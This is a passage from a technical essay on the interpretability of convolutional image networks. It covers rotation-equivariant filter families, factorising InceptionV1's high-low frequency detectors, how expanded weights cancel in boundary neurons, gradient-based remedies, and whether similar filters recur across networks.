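Away from the centre, the weights at one fixed position no longer form a circulant matrix, because the same position lies on the tangent of one neuron and to the side of another. In *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex*, Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018) build the rotation into the full set of weights. Each filter has eight versions, spaced 45 degrees apart. The network produces each version from the previous one by rotating the weights for each input map within the window and shifting the order of the input maps by one step.

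The circulant form therefore returns at every position when each neuron's window is turned back to a common angle. For angles 90 degrees apart, where a square grid can be rotated exactly, the rank of the whole stacked matrix is the number of different waves that occur in at least one position of the turned window. This rank can exceed the rank at the centre if the weights off the tangent have a different profile, but it can never exceed the number of input neurons.

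A family can need many components and still have structure. The network that Ecker and colleagues built stores one learned template for every eight filters, even though those filters may share no fixed mixture of inputs. A researcher could find such a template in an ordinary network by rotating the windows and relabelling the input neurons before factorising. The four ideal curve detectors would then have identical weights. The researcher would need to know the inputs' preferred angles in advance, which was not necessary for factorising the high-low frequency detectors.

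A family can be understood even when its list of components is long. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial network by hand, using the ideas they found in InceptionV1's weights. Its curve neurons approximate those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and angles, at least on drawn curves.

### Sharper tuning needs more components

The four curve detectors can be built from just two signed components because their weights contain only one kind of wave. A narrow profile needs many waves, just as a short click contains more sound frequencies than a steady tone. The next table shows the same calculation for eight evenly spaced angles or hues. The last column shows the result when the positive and negative parts are separated before factorising.

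| Weights from the eight inputs | Signed components | One-sided NMF | Separated signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine of the difference | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| +1 for the same, −1 for the opposite | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| +1 for the same, −½ for each neighbour | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| +1 for the same, 0 for the rest | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A cosine profile needs two signed components however many angles there are. A profile of +1 and −1 needs two at four angles and four at eight, because it becomes narrower relative to the circle. Separating the signs saves no components in any of these cases.

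The third row resembles the hue circuit that Olah and colleagues describe between two layers of colour centre-surround neurons. Each later neuron is excited by the earlier neuron of the same hue and inhibited by those of similar hues, while the weights from very different hues are close to zero. They add that inhibition comes from very different hues in early layers, and from similar hues once the network has separated the very different ones. If so, the number of components should grow with depth, from roughly that of the first two rows towards that of the third, though nobody appears to have measured this. Their diagram again shows neurons with simpler weights, and others respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, through more complicated weights.

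Exact rank exaggerates the difference, because many of the waves may be weak. If the weights follow a bell curve around the preferred angle with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, three signed components cover more than 98% of the squared weight. With a standard deviation of 30 degrees, three cover about 74% and five about 94%. The curve detectors in mixed3b have bell-shaped tuning curves, but these don't give the width of the profile in the weights, because they describe responses after several ReLUs, which can sharpen broad tuning.

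Engineers who design filters face the same trade-off. In *Steerable Wedge Filters for Local Orientation Analysis*, Simoncelli and Farid (1996) build filters that distinguish a line that ends from one that continues. Each extra wave makes the tuning narrower and adds two filters to the basis. Ten filters gave blurred responses to a cross and a corner, while eighteen separated the arms.

### Contrast to centre: the same pattern transposed

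Olah and colleagues point out that the weights that combine green–purple contrast neurons into centre-surround neurons form the same pattern as those of the high-low frequency detectors, but with inputs and outputs exchanged. The spatial map therefore rotates with the angle of the input neuron rather than the output neuron.

This exchange changes the number of channel factors. Suppose the maps have the ideal cosine form and the inputs are 90 degrees apart. The matrix for a single centre-surround neuron, with window positions as rows and input neurons as columns, then has four columns: a horizontal map, a vertical map and their negatives. Factoring it requires two signed components, three components with one-sided NMF, or four with separated signs. One output neuron can therefore need more channel factors than all fifteen high-low frequency detectors together.

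A few components are again enough if the matrix instead has a row for each input neuron at each position and a column for each output neuron. The green–purple and purple–green centre-surround neurons have roughly opposite weights, so one signed component or two non-negative ones describe both. For this type of circuit, researchers should look for groups of outputs that share a spatial arrangement of inputs, rather than for mixtures of inputs that a family of outputs shares.

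Some circuits are equivariant→equivariant for rotation but equivariant→invariant for hue. In one such circuit, colour-contrast neurons of all hues excite a line detector if the colour changes across the line and inhibit it if the colour changes along the line. All the hues at one angle can go into a single mixture, so adding hues does not add components. For a horizontal and a vertical line detector, two non-negative mixtures are enough, one for each direction of colour change. Circuits with oriented inputs therefore do not always need many components, especially when the outputs distinguish only a few angles.

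### How much equivariance networks learn

The circuits above are hand-picked examples, but Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured whole layers. They took each channel's responses to a rotated image and searched for the channel whose responses to the original image, rotated in the same way, correlated with them most strongly. That correlation is the equivariance score. For the invariance score, they compared the channel only with itself. They used correlation because the more common cosine similarity rises with a layer's average activity, whatever the pattern.

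The tests covered four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a related model called MLP-Mixer, all trained on ImageNet. They used 2,000 validation images and rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In the early parts of all six models, features were more equivariant than invariant, as expected if rotated families are common there. The convolutional networks had higher scores in their intermediate layers than the other two models.

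The measure can overstate or understate equivariance. Some of the gap between equivariance and invariance is due to chance, because equivariance takes the best match among hundreds of channels, while invariance uses a single fixed comparison. Testing with 90-degree rotations can also underrate a real family. In a ring of ten neurons, 90 degrees is two and a half steps, so the nearest neuron is 18 degrees off.

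Bruintjes and colleagues tested whether the task affects rotation equivariance by training small convolutional networks on handwritten digits that were upright, randomly rotated, or labelled by both digit and rotation. Equivariance was about the same in all three cases until late in the network. Early layers seem to learn rotated features even when the task doesn't require them, perhaps because lines and edges occur at many angles in any set of images.

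They also found that narrow networks learned more equivariance than wide ones, and that networks trained on randomly cropped images learned more than those trained without random cropping. The measure is biased toward wide layers, which have more channels in which to find a chance match, so this bias can't explain the result for width. Both experiments tested shifts of the image, not rotations, so they provide little evidence about orientation families.

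Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they put no effort into tuning it, but it learned counterparts of the curve, boundary and oriented-fur detectors in mixed3b. This is good evidence that those families are more than a convenient way to sort neurons.

### A theorem about equivariant layers

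Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that under certain conditions a symmetric network must have symmetric layers. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for every image and its mirror image. Mirroring the first-layer weights has the same effect as mirroring the input, so it doesn't change the function the network computes. Suppose the network is also identifiable, meaning that two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by a relabelling of neurons within layers (and, for some activation functions, a change of scale or sign). Then the mirrored weights must be a relabelling of the original ones, so each first-layer neuron either is its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner. Similar reasoning extends the symmetry to the later layers.

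Identifiability is the hardest condition to meet. A network with idle or duplicate neurons isn't identifiable, but the theorem still applies if removing them makes the network identifiable. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent, but it remains an open problem for deep ReLU networks. The proof doesn't cover skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers and are common in modern networks.

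Small experiments by Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate why the activation function matters. They trained four-layer networks on small photographs and, in the second half of training, penalised them for treating mirror images differently. With the hyperbolic tangent, the first-layer filters were either symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign reversed. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, many filters instead had a partner that was their negative, especially when the task was to reproduce the image. Two such neurons can pass a value through the layer unchanged, because subtracting one output from the other cancels the effect of the activation function. This also works with ReLU.

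The theorem fits some of InceptionV1's families better than others. Mirroring a photograph of a dog does not change its correct label, so a good classifier should be nearly invariant to mirroring, and the middle layers do contain many mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts that face left and right. But ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, and nothing requires the network to classify them equally well at every angle. The early orientation families therefore need another explanation, and the digit experiments suggest that the images matter more than the task. Even where the theorem applies exactly, it does not determine which relabelling a layer uses. A layer of only invariant neurons would satisfy it as well as a layer full of rotated families, so the theorem cannot predict how many components a family will need.

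## How the next layer uses these families, and where linear weights mislead

Mixed3b, the layer after mixed3a, uses the high-low frequency detectors mostly to find object boundaries. Many boundary detectors respond to a change in texture regardless of which side is finer. Expanded weights represent this poorly because the contributions from opposite arrangements of fine and coarse texture cancel when added.

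### From changes in texture to object boundaries

Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the total weight they receive from the fifteen detectors, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Of the top 20 neurons, eight take part in some form of boundary detection. The family also contributes to detectors for bumps, divots, lines and curves, and to at least one centre-surround neuron, one pattern detector and one texture detector.

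It is hard to tell whether eight out of 20 is unusually high, because the article doesn't report what share of all 480 neurons in mixed3b detect boundaries. The ranking also doesn't account for how often each detector is active. A better ranking would come from silencing the fifteen detectors and measuring how much each mixed3b neuron's response to photographs changes.

Neuron 345, one of the object-boundary detectors, responds to vertical boundaries by combining edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines, and changes in texture. Any one of these cues can occur inside an object, as edges do on a striped shirt, so a combination is better evidence of a boundary between objects. The high-low frequency detectors for vertical boundaries excite neuron 345 along a vertical line in its window. Those that detect fine texture on the left excite it about as strongly as those that detect it on the right.

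Schubert and colleagues call the side on which a detector prefers fine texture its polarity. They show that three more object-boundary detectors (376, 368 and 151) also give very similar weights to detectors that share an orientation but differ in polarity. This makes sense for finding objects, since a furry animal may stand in front of a plain wall or a plain vase in front of a bookshelf. Boundary detectors that ignore polarity also need to cover only half the circle of directions.

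Neuron 314 is a double-boundary detector, and its negative weights are as informative as its positive ones. Frequency detectors at some angles excite it where a boundary should be, and others inhibit it where a boundary would interrupt a surface that should be continuous. For example, a neuron that detects a vertical strip, such as a pole, should be excited by texture changes across the strip's left and right sides. A texture change across a horizontal line in the middle should inhibit it, because that would mean the pole stops there. A strong response then implies both that the sides are present and that the surface between them continues. As with neuron 345, polarity makes little difference to how neuron 314 uses these inputs.

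Some neurons with strong weights from the family don't depend mainly on it. Neuron 276, a centre-surround texture detector, also relies heavily on other centre-surround and texture neurons. Neuron 365, which detects an hourglass shape, also receives strong weights from the family. In mixed4a and later layers, the frequency detectors contribute indirectly to more complex shapes, through the boundaries and continuous surfaces that mixed3b detects.

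### Why the weights of a boundary detector cancel

Expanded weights, which multiply through mixed3a and ignore its ReLU, make fine texture in conv2d2 appear to have hardly any effect on neuron 345. Voss and colleagues demonstrate this with conv2d2 neuron 89. It strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, but its expanded weights to neuron 345 are close to zero.

A small example shows why. Let $L$ and $R$ be the activity of a fine-texture neuron to the left and right of a vertical line. Detector A responds to fine texture on the left and detector B to fine texture on the right. Leaving out coarse texture and biases, a boundary neuron that adds the two with equal weight computes

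$$\max(0,\,L-R)+\max(0,\,R-L)=|L-R|$$

Without the ReLU, the same sum is $(L-R)+(R-L)=0$, whatever the image.

| $L$ | $R$ | Detector A | Detector B | Boundary neuron | Expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine texture on the left excites the boundary neuron if the right side is smooth and inhibits it if the right side is even finer. A single number can't describe an effect whose sign depends on context, and the two effects add up to zero.

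Partial cancellation may be more misleading than a zero. If the boundary neuron gives detector A a weight of 1 and detector B a weight of 0.8, it responds strongly to both arrangements, and the effect of $L$ is either +1 or −0.8. But the expanded weights are +0.2 for $L$ and −0.2 for $R$, which a researcher would read as a weak preference for fine texture on the left.

The same problem can arise wherever a neuron responds to two opposite patterns. For example, in simplified versions of the complex Gabors and the black-and-white detectors, the expanded weights back to the pixels would also cancel.

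An ablation could test the diagnosis for neuron 345 by setting the fine-texture neurons of conv2d2 to zero and showing the network photographs with vertical changes in texture. If Voss and colleagues are right, the neuron's response should fall, whereas the expanded weights imply that it would hardly change. The response probably wouldn't fall to zero, because edges and colour contrasts would still excite the neuron.

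### Gradients in place of fixed weights

*Visualizing Weights* names three remedies and leaves the details to a future article. All three use the gradient, which is how much the later neuron's response changes when an earlier neuron's activity increases slightly. For one input and one neuron two layers later, it is

$$g=\sum_k v_k\,m_k\,u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the weight from the input to detector $k$, $v_k$ is the weight from that detector to the later neuron, and $m_k$ is 1 if the detector is active and 0 if it is not. (This assumes that the later neuron is itself active.) Expanded weights set every $m_k$ to 1. In the example, that switches on detectors A and B together, which no image can do.

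One remedy is to find the largest and smallest gradients that the network can achieve between the two neurons. For $L$ these are +1, when detector A is active and B is inactive, and −1, when B is active and A is inactive. The neurons therefore interact even though their expanded weight is zero. If each $m_k$ could be chosen freely, the largest gradient would be the sum of the positive routes and the smallest would be the sum of the negative ones. Computing these sums takes little more work than computing expanded weights, but they are only bounds, because reaching them may require detectors that no image activates at the same time. Finding the true maximum requires searching over images.

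Another remedy is to take the gradient on a particular image. With $L=3$ and $R=1$, the gradient is +1 for $L$ and −1 for $R$, and with the activities swapped the signs reverse. In a ReLU network this is the exact slope at that image, with no linear approximation of the layers in between. But it describes only one case, and it can miss inputs that matter. When $L$ and $R$ are equal, both detectors output zero and a program will typically return a gradient of zero. Averaging the gradient over many images doesn't help, because the two cases cancel again.

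The remaining remedy is to factorise the gradients over many images, which keeps the cases apart if the signs are handled properly. Put one image in each row and the gradients for $L$ and $R$ in the columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 1, so SVD returns a single pattern, (1, −1), which is present in a positive amount in one image and a negative amount in the other. If each image may contain only non-negative amounts, two patterns are needed, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), one for each polarity. The rule is similar to the one for the high-low frequency detectors, except that here the amounts in the images must be non-negative and the patterns over input neurons may have either sign.

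One can also multiply each gradient by itself before averaging, so that opposite signs no longer cancel. In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used such an average to study how networks learn. For each image patch, they took the gradient of the network's output and formed its outer product $gg^{\mathsf T}$ (the table of all products of its entries), then averaged the results. In every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with $W^{\mathsf T}W$, which describes how the weights in a layer's filters vary together.

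For the boundary neuron, the average outer product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

whose main direction is again (1, −1), so the contrast between left and right survives the averaging. A neuron that used only detector A would give the same matrix at half the strength, if half the images favoured each side. The outer product therefore needs the ordinary average gradient beside it. That average is zero for the boundary neuron and (0.5, −0.5) for the neuron with one polarity.

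The high correlations don't make gradients and weights interchangeable. Beaglehole and colleagues prove their proposed relation only for a single training step under restrictive assumptions, and *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which the two matrices are nearly uncorrelated.

### Which remedies later work has carried out

Gradients on individual images are now a standard tool, and several groups have clustered or factorised them. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used these gradients in *PURE* to separate the features that one neuron detects. They took the 100 images that activated a neuron most. For each image, they multiplied the activity of every neuron in the layer below by its gradient, which estimates how much that input contributed. They then clustered the images by the resulting lists. Images in the same cluster were more similar, as measured by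 a separate vision model, than images grouped by activity alone.

In the boundary example, this calculation gives (3, −1) for fine texture on the left and (−1, 3) for fine texture on the right, which clustering should separate easily. But as with NMF, the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance, so getting two clusters is not evidence that a neuron has two cases. Dreyer and colleagues tested only the second-to-last layer of ResNet models, where neurons respond to things like dogs and mazes.

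Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, come closer to factorising gradients over many images. For each of 50,000 photographs, they measured how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the top class score by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few patterns from a learned list, to split these contributions into groups of channels that act together. Removing channels selected using these groups damaged recognition of the chosen class more reliably than removing channels selected from activity alone.

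Melander and colleagues found that, in early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions also had large negative contributions at others, which suggests that cancellation is common in early vision. This link weakened with depth. Neuron 345 has a related but slightly different problem, because its cancellation occurs between routes through different detectors. Melander and colleagues also summed each channel's contributions over all positions before factorising, which would discard the difference between left and right that a boundary detector depends on.

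Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, deal directly with cancelling routes. They give every path through the network its own score, computed by multiplying the gradients along the path and adding up the results as the input grows from a baseline to its full value. All the scores together equal the change in the output. With a baseline of zero, the boundary neuron has four paths:

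| Path | $L=3,\ R=1$ | $L=1,\ R=3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ through detector A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $R$ through detector A | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $L$ through detector B | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| $R$ through detector B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Even the averages show that fine texture on the left acts mainly through detector A and fine texture on the right mainly through detector B.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a first-layer neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3, because the excitatory and inhibitory effects of its 16,384 paths to that score nearly cancelled. In a model of the mouse retina, they applied PCA to 256 path scores recorded during a film clip, and four components accounted for 88% of the variance for one cell. This analysis closely resembles the proposal to factorise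 gradients, but its rows are moments in a film instead of separate photographs, and it also preserves the intermediate neurons.

Published work on the largest achievable gradient is harder to find, and none of these studies analyzes neuron 345 or any other boundary detector in InceptionV1. The methods should transfer, since the target can be a hidden neuron's response instead of a class score. A good demonstration would recover the two polarities of neuron 345 from photographs, without using information about how mixed3a sorts them.

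### Components that combine different features

Voss and colleagues warn that a factorisation can produce polysemantic components. A basic factorisation of a boundary detector's weights, for example, puts frequency detectors of both polarities into one component, because the two kinds have nearly the same spatial layout of weights. A single mixture and a single map therefore describe both.

For neuron 345 alone, the combined component is a reasonable summary, because the neuron treats both polarities alike. But if we explain the component by its own inputs, the effects cancel again, because fine texture on the left excites half of the mixture and inhibits the other half.

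The HF-factor could also be polysemantic in a less obvious way, because it might detect the fine texture in fur, printed text and foliage through separate sets of neurons. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes a method that could test this. They studied an AlexNet neuron that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. For each group of images, they removed as many connections as possible while preserving the neuron's response to that group. As they pruned more heavily, each circuit lost its response to the other group first. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer connections but diverged in later layers. When they split the same images at random instead, the two circuits were nearly the same, so the separation was not an artefact of pruning.

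Their method works for mixtures as well as neurons, so a researcher could apply it to the HF-factor with photographs of fur and text. If the circuits did not separate, that would support describing the HF-factor as a general detector of fine texture. Separation would be harder to interpret, because Hamblin and colleagues also found nearly separate circuits in a circle detector, one for each angle of arc they tested, and few people would call a circle detector polysemantic. The arcs belong to one shape, just as the two polarities of a texture change belong to one kind of boundary.

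### Mixtures and the activation function

The mismatch between mixtures and the ReLU becomes a problem when a researcher treats a mixture of conv2d2 neurons as a single unit and calculates its response from the previous layer. Calculating the mixture from the neurons' outputs avoids this problem, because those outputs have already passed through the ReLU.

The combined component of the boundary detector shows how large the error can be. With $L=3$ and $R=1$, detector A has a total of 2 before its ReLU and detector B has −2. The ReLUs turn these into 2 and 0, so an equal mixture has an activity of 2. Adding the totals before applying a single ReLU gives 0 instead. The error disappears when all the members of a mixture are active, because the ReLU then leaves their totals unchanged.

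One could measure the mismatch by comparing the HF-factor's true activity, on a large set of photographs, with the activity it would have if a single ReLU acted on the whole mixture. Close agreement would mean that the mismatch is harmless for that factor. It would also help to know how often some of its leading neurons are active while others are inactive. The agreement might be fairly close for texture neurons, since most kinds of fine texture may activate several of them, but the 2021 articles give no figures.

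### A separate set of components for each family

The HF-factor and the generic colour factor come from separate factorisations, but both may include some of the same conv2d2 neurons. Neuron 123, for example, belongs to the HF-factor but also responds to some bright colours, so it could belong to the colour factor too. Treating the two factors as separate parts of the network would then count some of its activity twice. Voss and colleagues see this kind of difficulty in giving each family its own factors.

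Factorising both families together would show how much they share. If each needs two components on its own and the combined matrix needs four for the same error, they share little. If three are enough, the families share one mixture. Whether the overlap affects behaviour could be tested by removing the HF-factor's part of the activity in conv2d2, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring the neurons that separate colour from black and white. If their responses to coloured patches change a lot, the families are not independent, and a complete account of one must include the other.

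### Small weights

A least-squares fit depends mostly on the large weights, but many small weights can together supply much of a neuron's input. Suppose a neuron has 192 inputs, five with weights of 0.7 and 187 with weights of 0.05. The small weights account for only 16% of the sum of squared weights, but if all the inputs are equally active, they supply 73% of the neuron's total input. Voss and colleagues suspect that polysemantic neurons make the small weights more important, and hope that networks trained to have few connections will be easier to study.

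Hamblin and colleagues provide some evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. They pruned the circuits of 60 neurons in each of several networks, including AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 and an Inception model. Choosing which connections to keep by gradient preserved the neurons' responses to 2,000 images better than choosing the same number by weight. Their gradient scores use absolute values, so opposite effects on different images do not cancel.

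This result applies to circuits that run through several layers. A connection deep in the network can have a large weight and still have no effect on the chosen neuron, because all the later connections on that route are weak. Weights that enter the neuron directly have no later connections to weaken their effect, so their size may be a better guide to their importance. Results also varied greatly between neurons. In AlexNet, a circuit of 13 connections closely reproduced the responses of one third-layer neuron that originally depended on 12,864, while the responses of other neurons degraded quickly as connections were removed.

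To test this on the high-low frequency detectors, one could delete their incoming weights, smallest first, and track their responses to photographs and to the rotated test images. If deleting half the weights changes the responses little, the two factors probably haven't missed much among the smallest weights. One could also do the reverse, deleting the five leading neurons of each factor and checking whether the rest still produce a preference for fine texture on one side. If they do, the preference is spread over far more neurons than the published lists show.

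## Whether the components recur in other networks and in the mouse visual cortex

The HF-factor and the LF-factor would be of limited interest if they existed only in InceptionV1. In 2021 the Circuits researchers found similar detectors and factors in a few other networks. Later studies compared the weights of whole layers across networks, and in 2026 neuroscientists described mouse neurons that prefer fine patterns in one part of their receptive field and coarse patterns in the other. Only the 2021 work is direct evidence about this family's components, because the whole-layer comparisons pool neurons of every kind and the mouse recordings show what neurons respond to but not the weights that produce the response.

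### The same detectors in other networks

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows matching neurons from three other networks and pairs of factors from three, but the two lists only partly overlap.

| Network | Layer | Depth | Detectors shown | Factors shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | yes | yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | yes | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | yes | yes |
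| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | yes | no |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | not given | no | yes |
| AlexNet trained on Places | not given | not given | three candidates | no |

Depth here means the layer's index divided by the number of layers. The range of 29 to 33% is this narrow partly by luck, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving one layer earlier or later would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

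The researchers matched the neurons by eye, comparing each one's feature visualisation with that of the most similar detector in InceptionV1. Every match is a single neuron, which is much stronger evidence than a mixture of neurons chosen to imitate a detector, because a suitable mixture might exist in almost any layer. According to the article, each network has a family that covers the full circle of angles, but it does not give the families' sizes or any tuning curves.

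The researchers repeated the factorisation they had used on InceptionV1 and extracted the two strongest components in each network. One component always looks like fine texture and the other like coarse texture, and their spatial maps are again nearly negatives of each other. The factorisation used the weights between neighbouring layers, with no bottleneck to multiply through, so a bottleneck cannot have created these components. The researchers again did not report how much more of the weights a third component would explain.

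AlexNet is the most informative case. Its factors combine first-layer neurons, many of which respond to edges at one particular angle. To respond to fine texture at any angle, the HF-factor would have to combine fine-grained filters at several angles. If it does, the factor can be invariant to angle even though the individual filters are not. A tuning curve for the factor would test this. The AlexNet result also has independent support, since Entezari and Bair had already found neurons in the network's second convolutional layer that prefer a boundary between sharp and blurred regions.

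In the version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, the researchers found candidates for three directions (down–up, left–right and up–down), which they describe only as approximate. This is some evidence that the family does not depend on ImageNet, but both collections consist of photographs, with the blurred backgrounds that cameras produce. The researchers accept that high-low frequency detectors might not arise in a network trained on a suitably artificial dataset.

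This is a small sample of convolutional networks, all trained to classify photographs, and the article does not describe a systematic search that could have found networks without the family. The detectors also occur outside InceptionV1, but how common they are is still an open question, especially in vision transformers, which the article does not cover.

### Spatial patterns common to whole layers

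Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared networks without picking out any neurons. They trained slightly simplified versions of VGG-11, a plain network with eight convolutional layers, and began with 7×7 windows to make the patterns easier to see. Every pair of an input channel and a neuron has its own grid of weights. For each layer, Guth and Ménard measured how the weights at two window positions $p$ and $q$ vary together across all these grids. Leaving out the subtraction of averages, this is

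$$K[p,q]=\frac{1}{C_{\text{in}}C_{\text{out}}}\sum_{c,o}W[p,c,o]\,W[q,c,o]$$

where $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input channels and neurons. The eigenvectors of this covariance matrix are spatial patterns at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue gives the amount of squared weight along its pattern. The method amounts to PCA on the grids.

The first layer had its own patterns, but from the second layer on, the leading eigenvectors were nearly the same at every depth, and a few of them dominated. They spread out slightly in later layers, and neighbouring patterns sometimes swapped ranks when their eigenvalues were close. The patterns were recognisably the same with 3×3 and 5×5 windows, and with training on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of tiny photographs, or on ImageNet reduced to the same 32×32 size. Even when Guth and Ménard trained a network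 on ImageNet with random labels, which it could only memorise, the patterns were just slightly distorted.

Agreement on this scale might suggest that the networks had all learned the same features. A much weaker explanation is available, though. Take a window of three positions in a row, in which every weight has variance 1, neighbours have a correlation of $\rho$, and the two ends have a correlation of $r$:

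$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho&r\\ \rho&1&\rho\\ r&\rho&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern (1, 0, −1), a slope from one side to the other, is an eigenvector for any values of $\rho$ and $r$. With $\rho=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, the other two are roughly (1, 1.2, 1), a smooth blob, and (1, −1.7, 1), a line with flanks of the opposite sign. Any layer with smooth filters and no overall preference for left or right will produce patterns like these. Changing the smoothness mainly changes the eigenvalues, and Guth and Ménard also found most of the difference between layers in the eigenvalues.

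The calculation also averages over channels, which discards the information that defines a family's components. For example, all the neurons in one layer might add the same mixture of inputs on the left and subtract it on the right, while each neuron in another layer does this with a different mixture of equal strength. Both layers would have the same $K$, but only the first would have a shared channel factor.

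In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) measured the covariance of the filters in a trained network, drew random filters with the same covariance, and used these as the starting weights of a new network. They worked mainly with ConvMixer, in which a depthwise convolution applies one spatial filter to each channel and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. Starting from the drawn filters almost always worked better than starting from ordinary random weights, even when the two networks differed in size. For a network with 256 channels, covariances from a 32-channel network worked better than covariances from a 256-channel network.

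Trockman and colleagues then wrote down a covariance formula that needs no trained network. It encodes little more than that filters have their largest weights near the centre and that neighbouring weights are similar. In some cases, networks with random filters drawn from this formula and frozen throughout training did better than ordinary networks. The benefit was greatest for large windows. They note that 3×3 windows naturally have very little structure to transfer.

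### Frozen filters and learned mixtures

In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split the convolutions of ResNets into a spatial part and a channel part, then froze one of the two at its random starting values. Networks that learned only the channel part, and therefore no spatial patterns, came close to the accuracy of fully trained networks, including on ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Networks that learned only the spatial part did far worse. ConvMixer gave the same result without any change to its design.

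This seems at odds with a family whose members differ only in spatial arrangement. If the arrangement matters so much, how can a network do without learning it? *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) gives the explanation. With enough linearly independent filters, the channel weights can combine them into any other filter. For example, suppose fine texture passes through two random filters with weights (2, 1) and (1, 3) for left and right. Multiplying the first by 0.8 and the second by −0.6 gives

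$$0.8\,(2,\,1)-0.6\,(1,\,3)=(1,\,-1)$$

which is the layout a high-low frequency detector needs. The network has learned a spatial arrangement, but stored it in the channel weights. A 3×3 window requires nine independent filters. If each channel passes through only one filter, several channels must also carry the same information.

Accuracy depends on more than whether the filters can be combined into any layout. In one test, Cazenavette and colleagues gave every input channel the same nine random 3×3 filters. These were almost certainly linearly independent, so the channel weights could still have built any layout, yet accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to highly correlated filters that extract the same information. Since the network could in principle have undone the correlation, the correlation probably also made training harder. Accuracy fell further with filters that only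 average the window, and collapsed with filters that pass each pixel through unchanged.

Guth and Ménard used their eigenvectors in the same way, replacing every learned spatial filter with ten fixed ones, the five leading eigenvectors and their negatives. The negatives preserve information that the ReLU after the filters would otherwise remove. Each input channel passes through all ten filters and then the ReLU, and the network learns only how to mix the results. This network recovered most of the original performance.

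Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, transferred frozen depthwise filters between networks trained on different datasets and found that even filters from deep layers remained useful. Their follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, also from 2025, reduced thousands of filters to eight, counting filters that differ only in scale and a constant offset as the same. Networks limited to these eight frozen filters exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

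In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) then showed that simple formulas describe all eight filters well. One is a smooth blob and another sharpens the image. Two are slopes that measure how brightness changes across a small area, one horizontally and one vertically. The remaining four are finer slopes placed slightly off centre. A reduced version of the network ConvNeXt reached almost the same accuracy with the formulas as with learned filters.

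A high-low frequency detector places its HF-factor along this kind of slope. Such slopes occur in many kinds of layers and networks, so the spatial half of the 2021 finding is unremarkable. The family is distinctive because its members attach the same two mixtures of inputs to these slopes, so evidence that the components recur has to come from the channel weights.

### Comparing channel weights between networks

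Channel weights are harder to compare because neuron 12 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another. Guth and Ménard dealt with this by showing the same images $x$ to both networks. Let $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ be the two lists of activities in a layer. They look for the rotation (strictly, the orthogonal matrix) $A$ that brings the two lists closest together:

$$\min_{A^{\mathsf T}A=I}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A\,\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\rVert^2$$

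This is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the second network contained the same neurons in a different order, $A$ would reorder them. A neuron in the next layer with weights $w$ corresponds to one with weights $Aw$ in the other network, because both give about the same output.

After alignment, they computed the covariance of the channel weights in each layer. Some of the apparent structure is noise, because the weights start out random and each layer has a limited number of neurons. They therefore zeroed every eigenvalue that random weights could have produced and shrank the rest. When the number of neurons equals the number of inputs, the cutoff is four times the variance of the initial weights.

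What remained had relatively few dimensions, especially in early layers, and low-rank approximations of the learned weights cost almost no performance. To describe the dimensionality, Guth and Ménard used an effective rank, the average position in the ranking weighted by eigenvalue:

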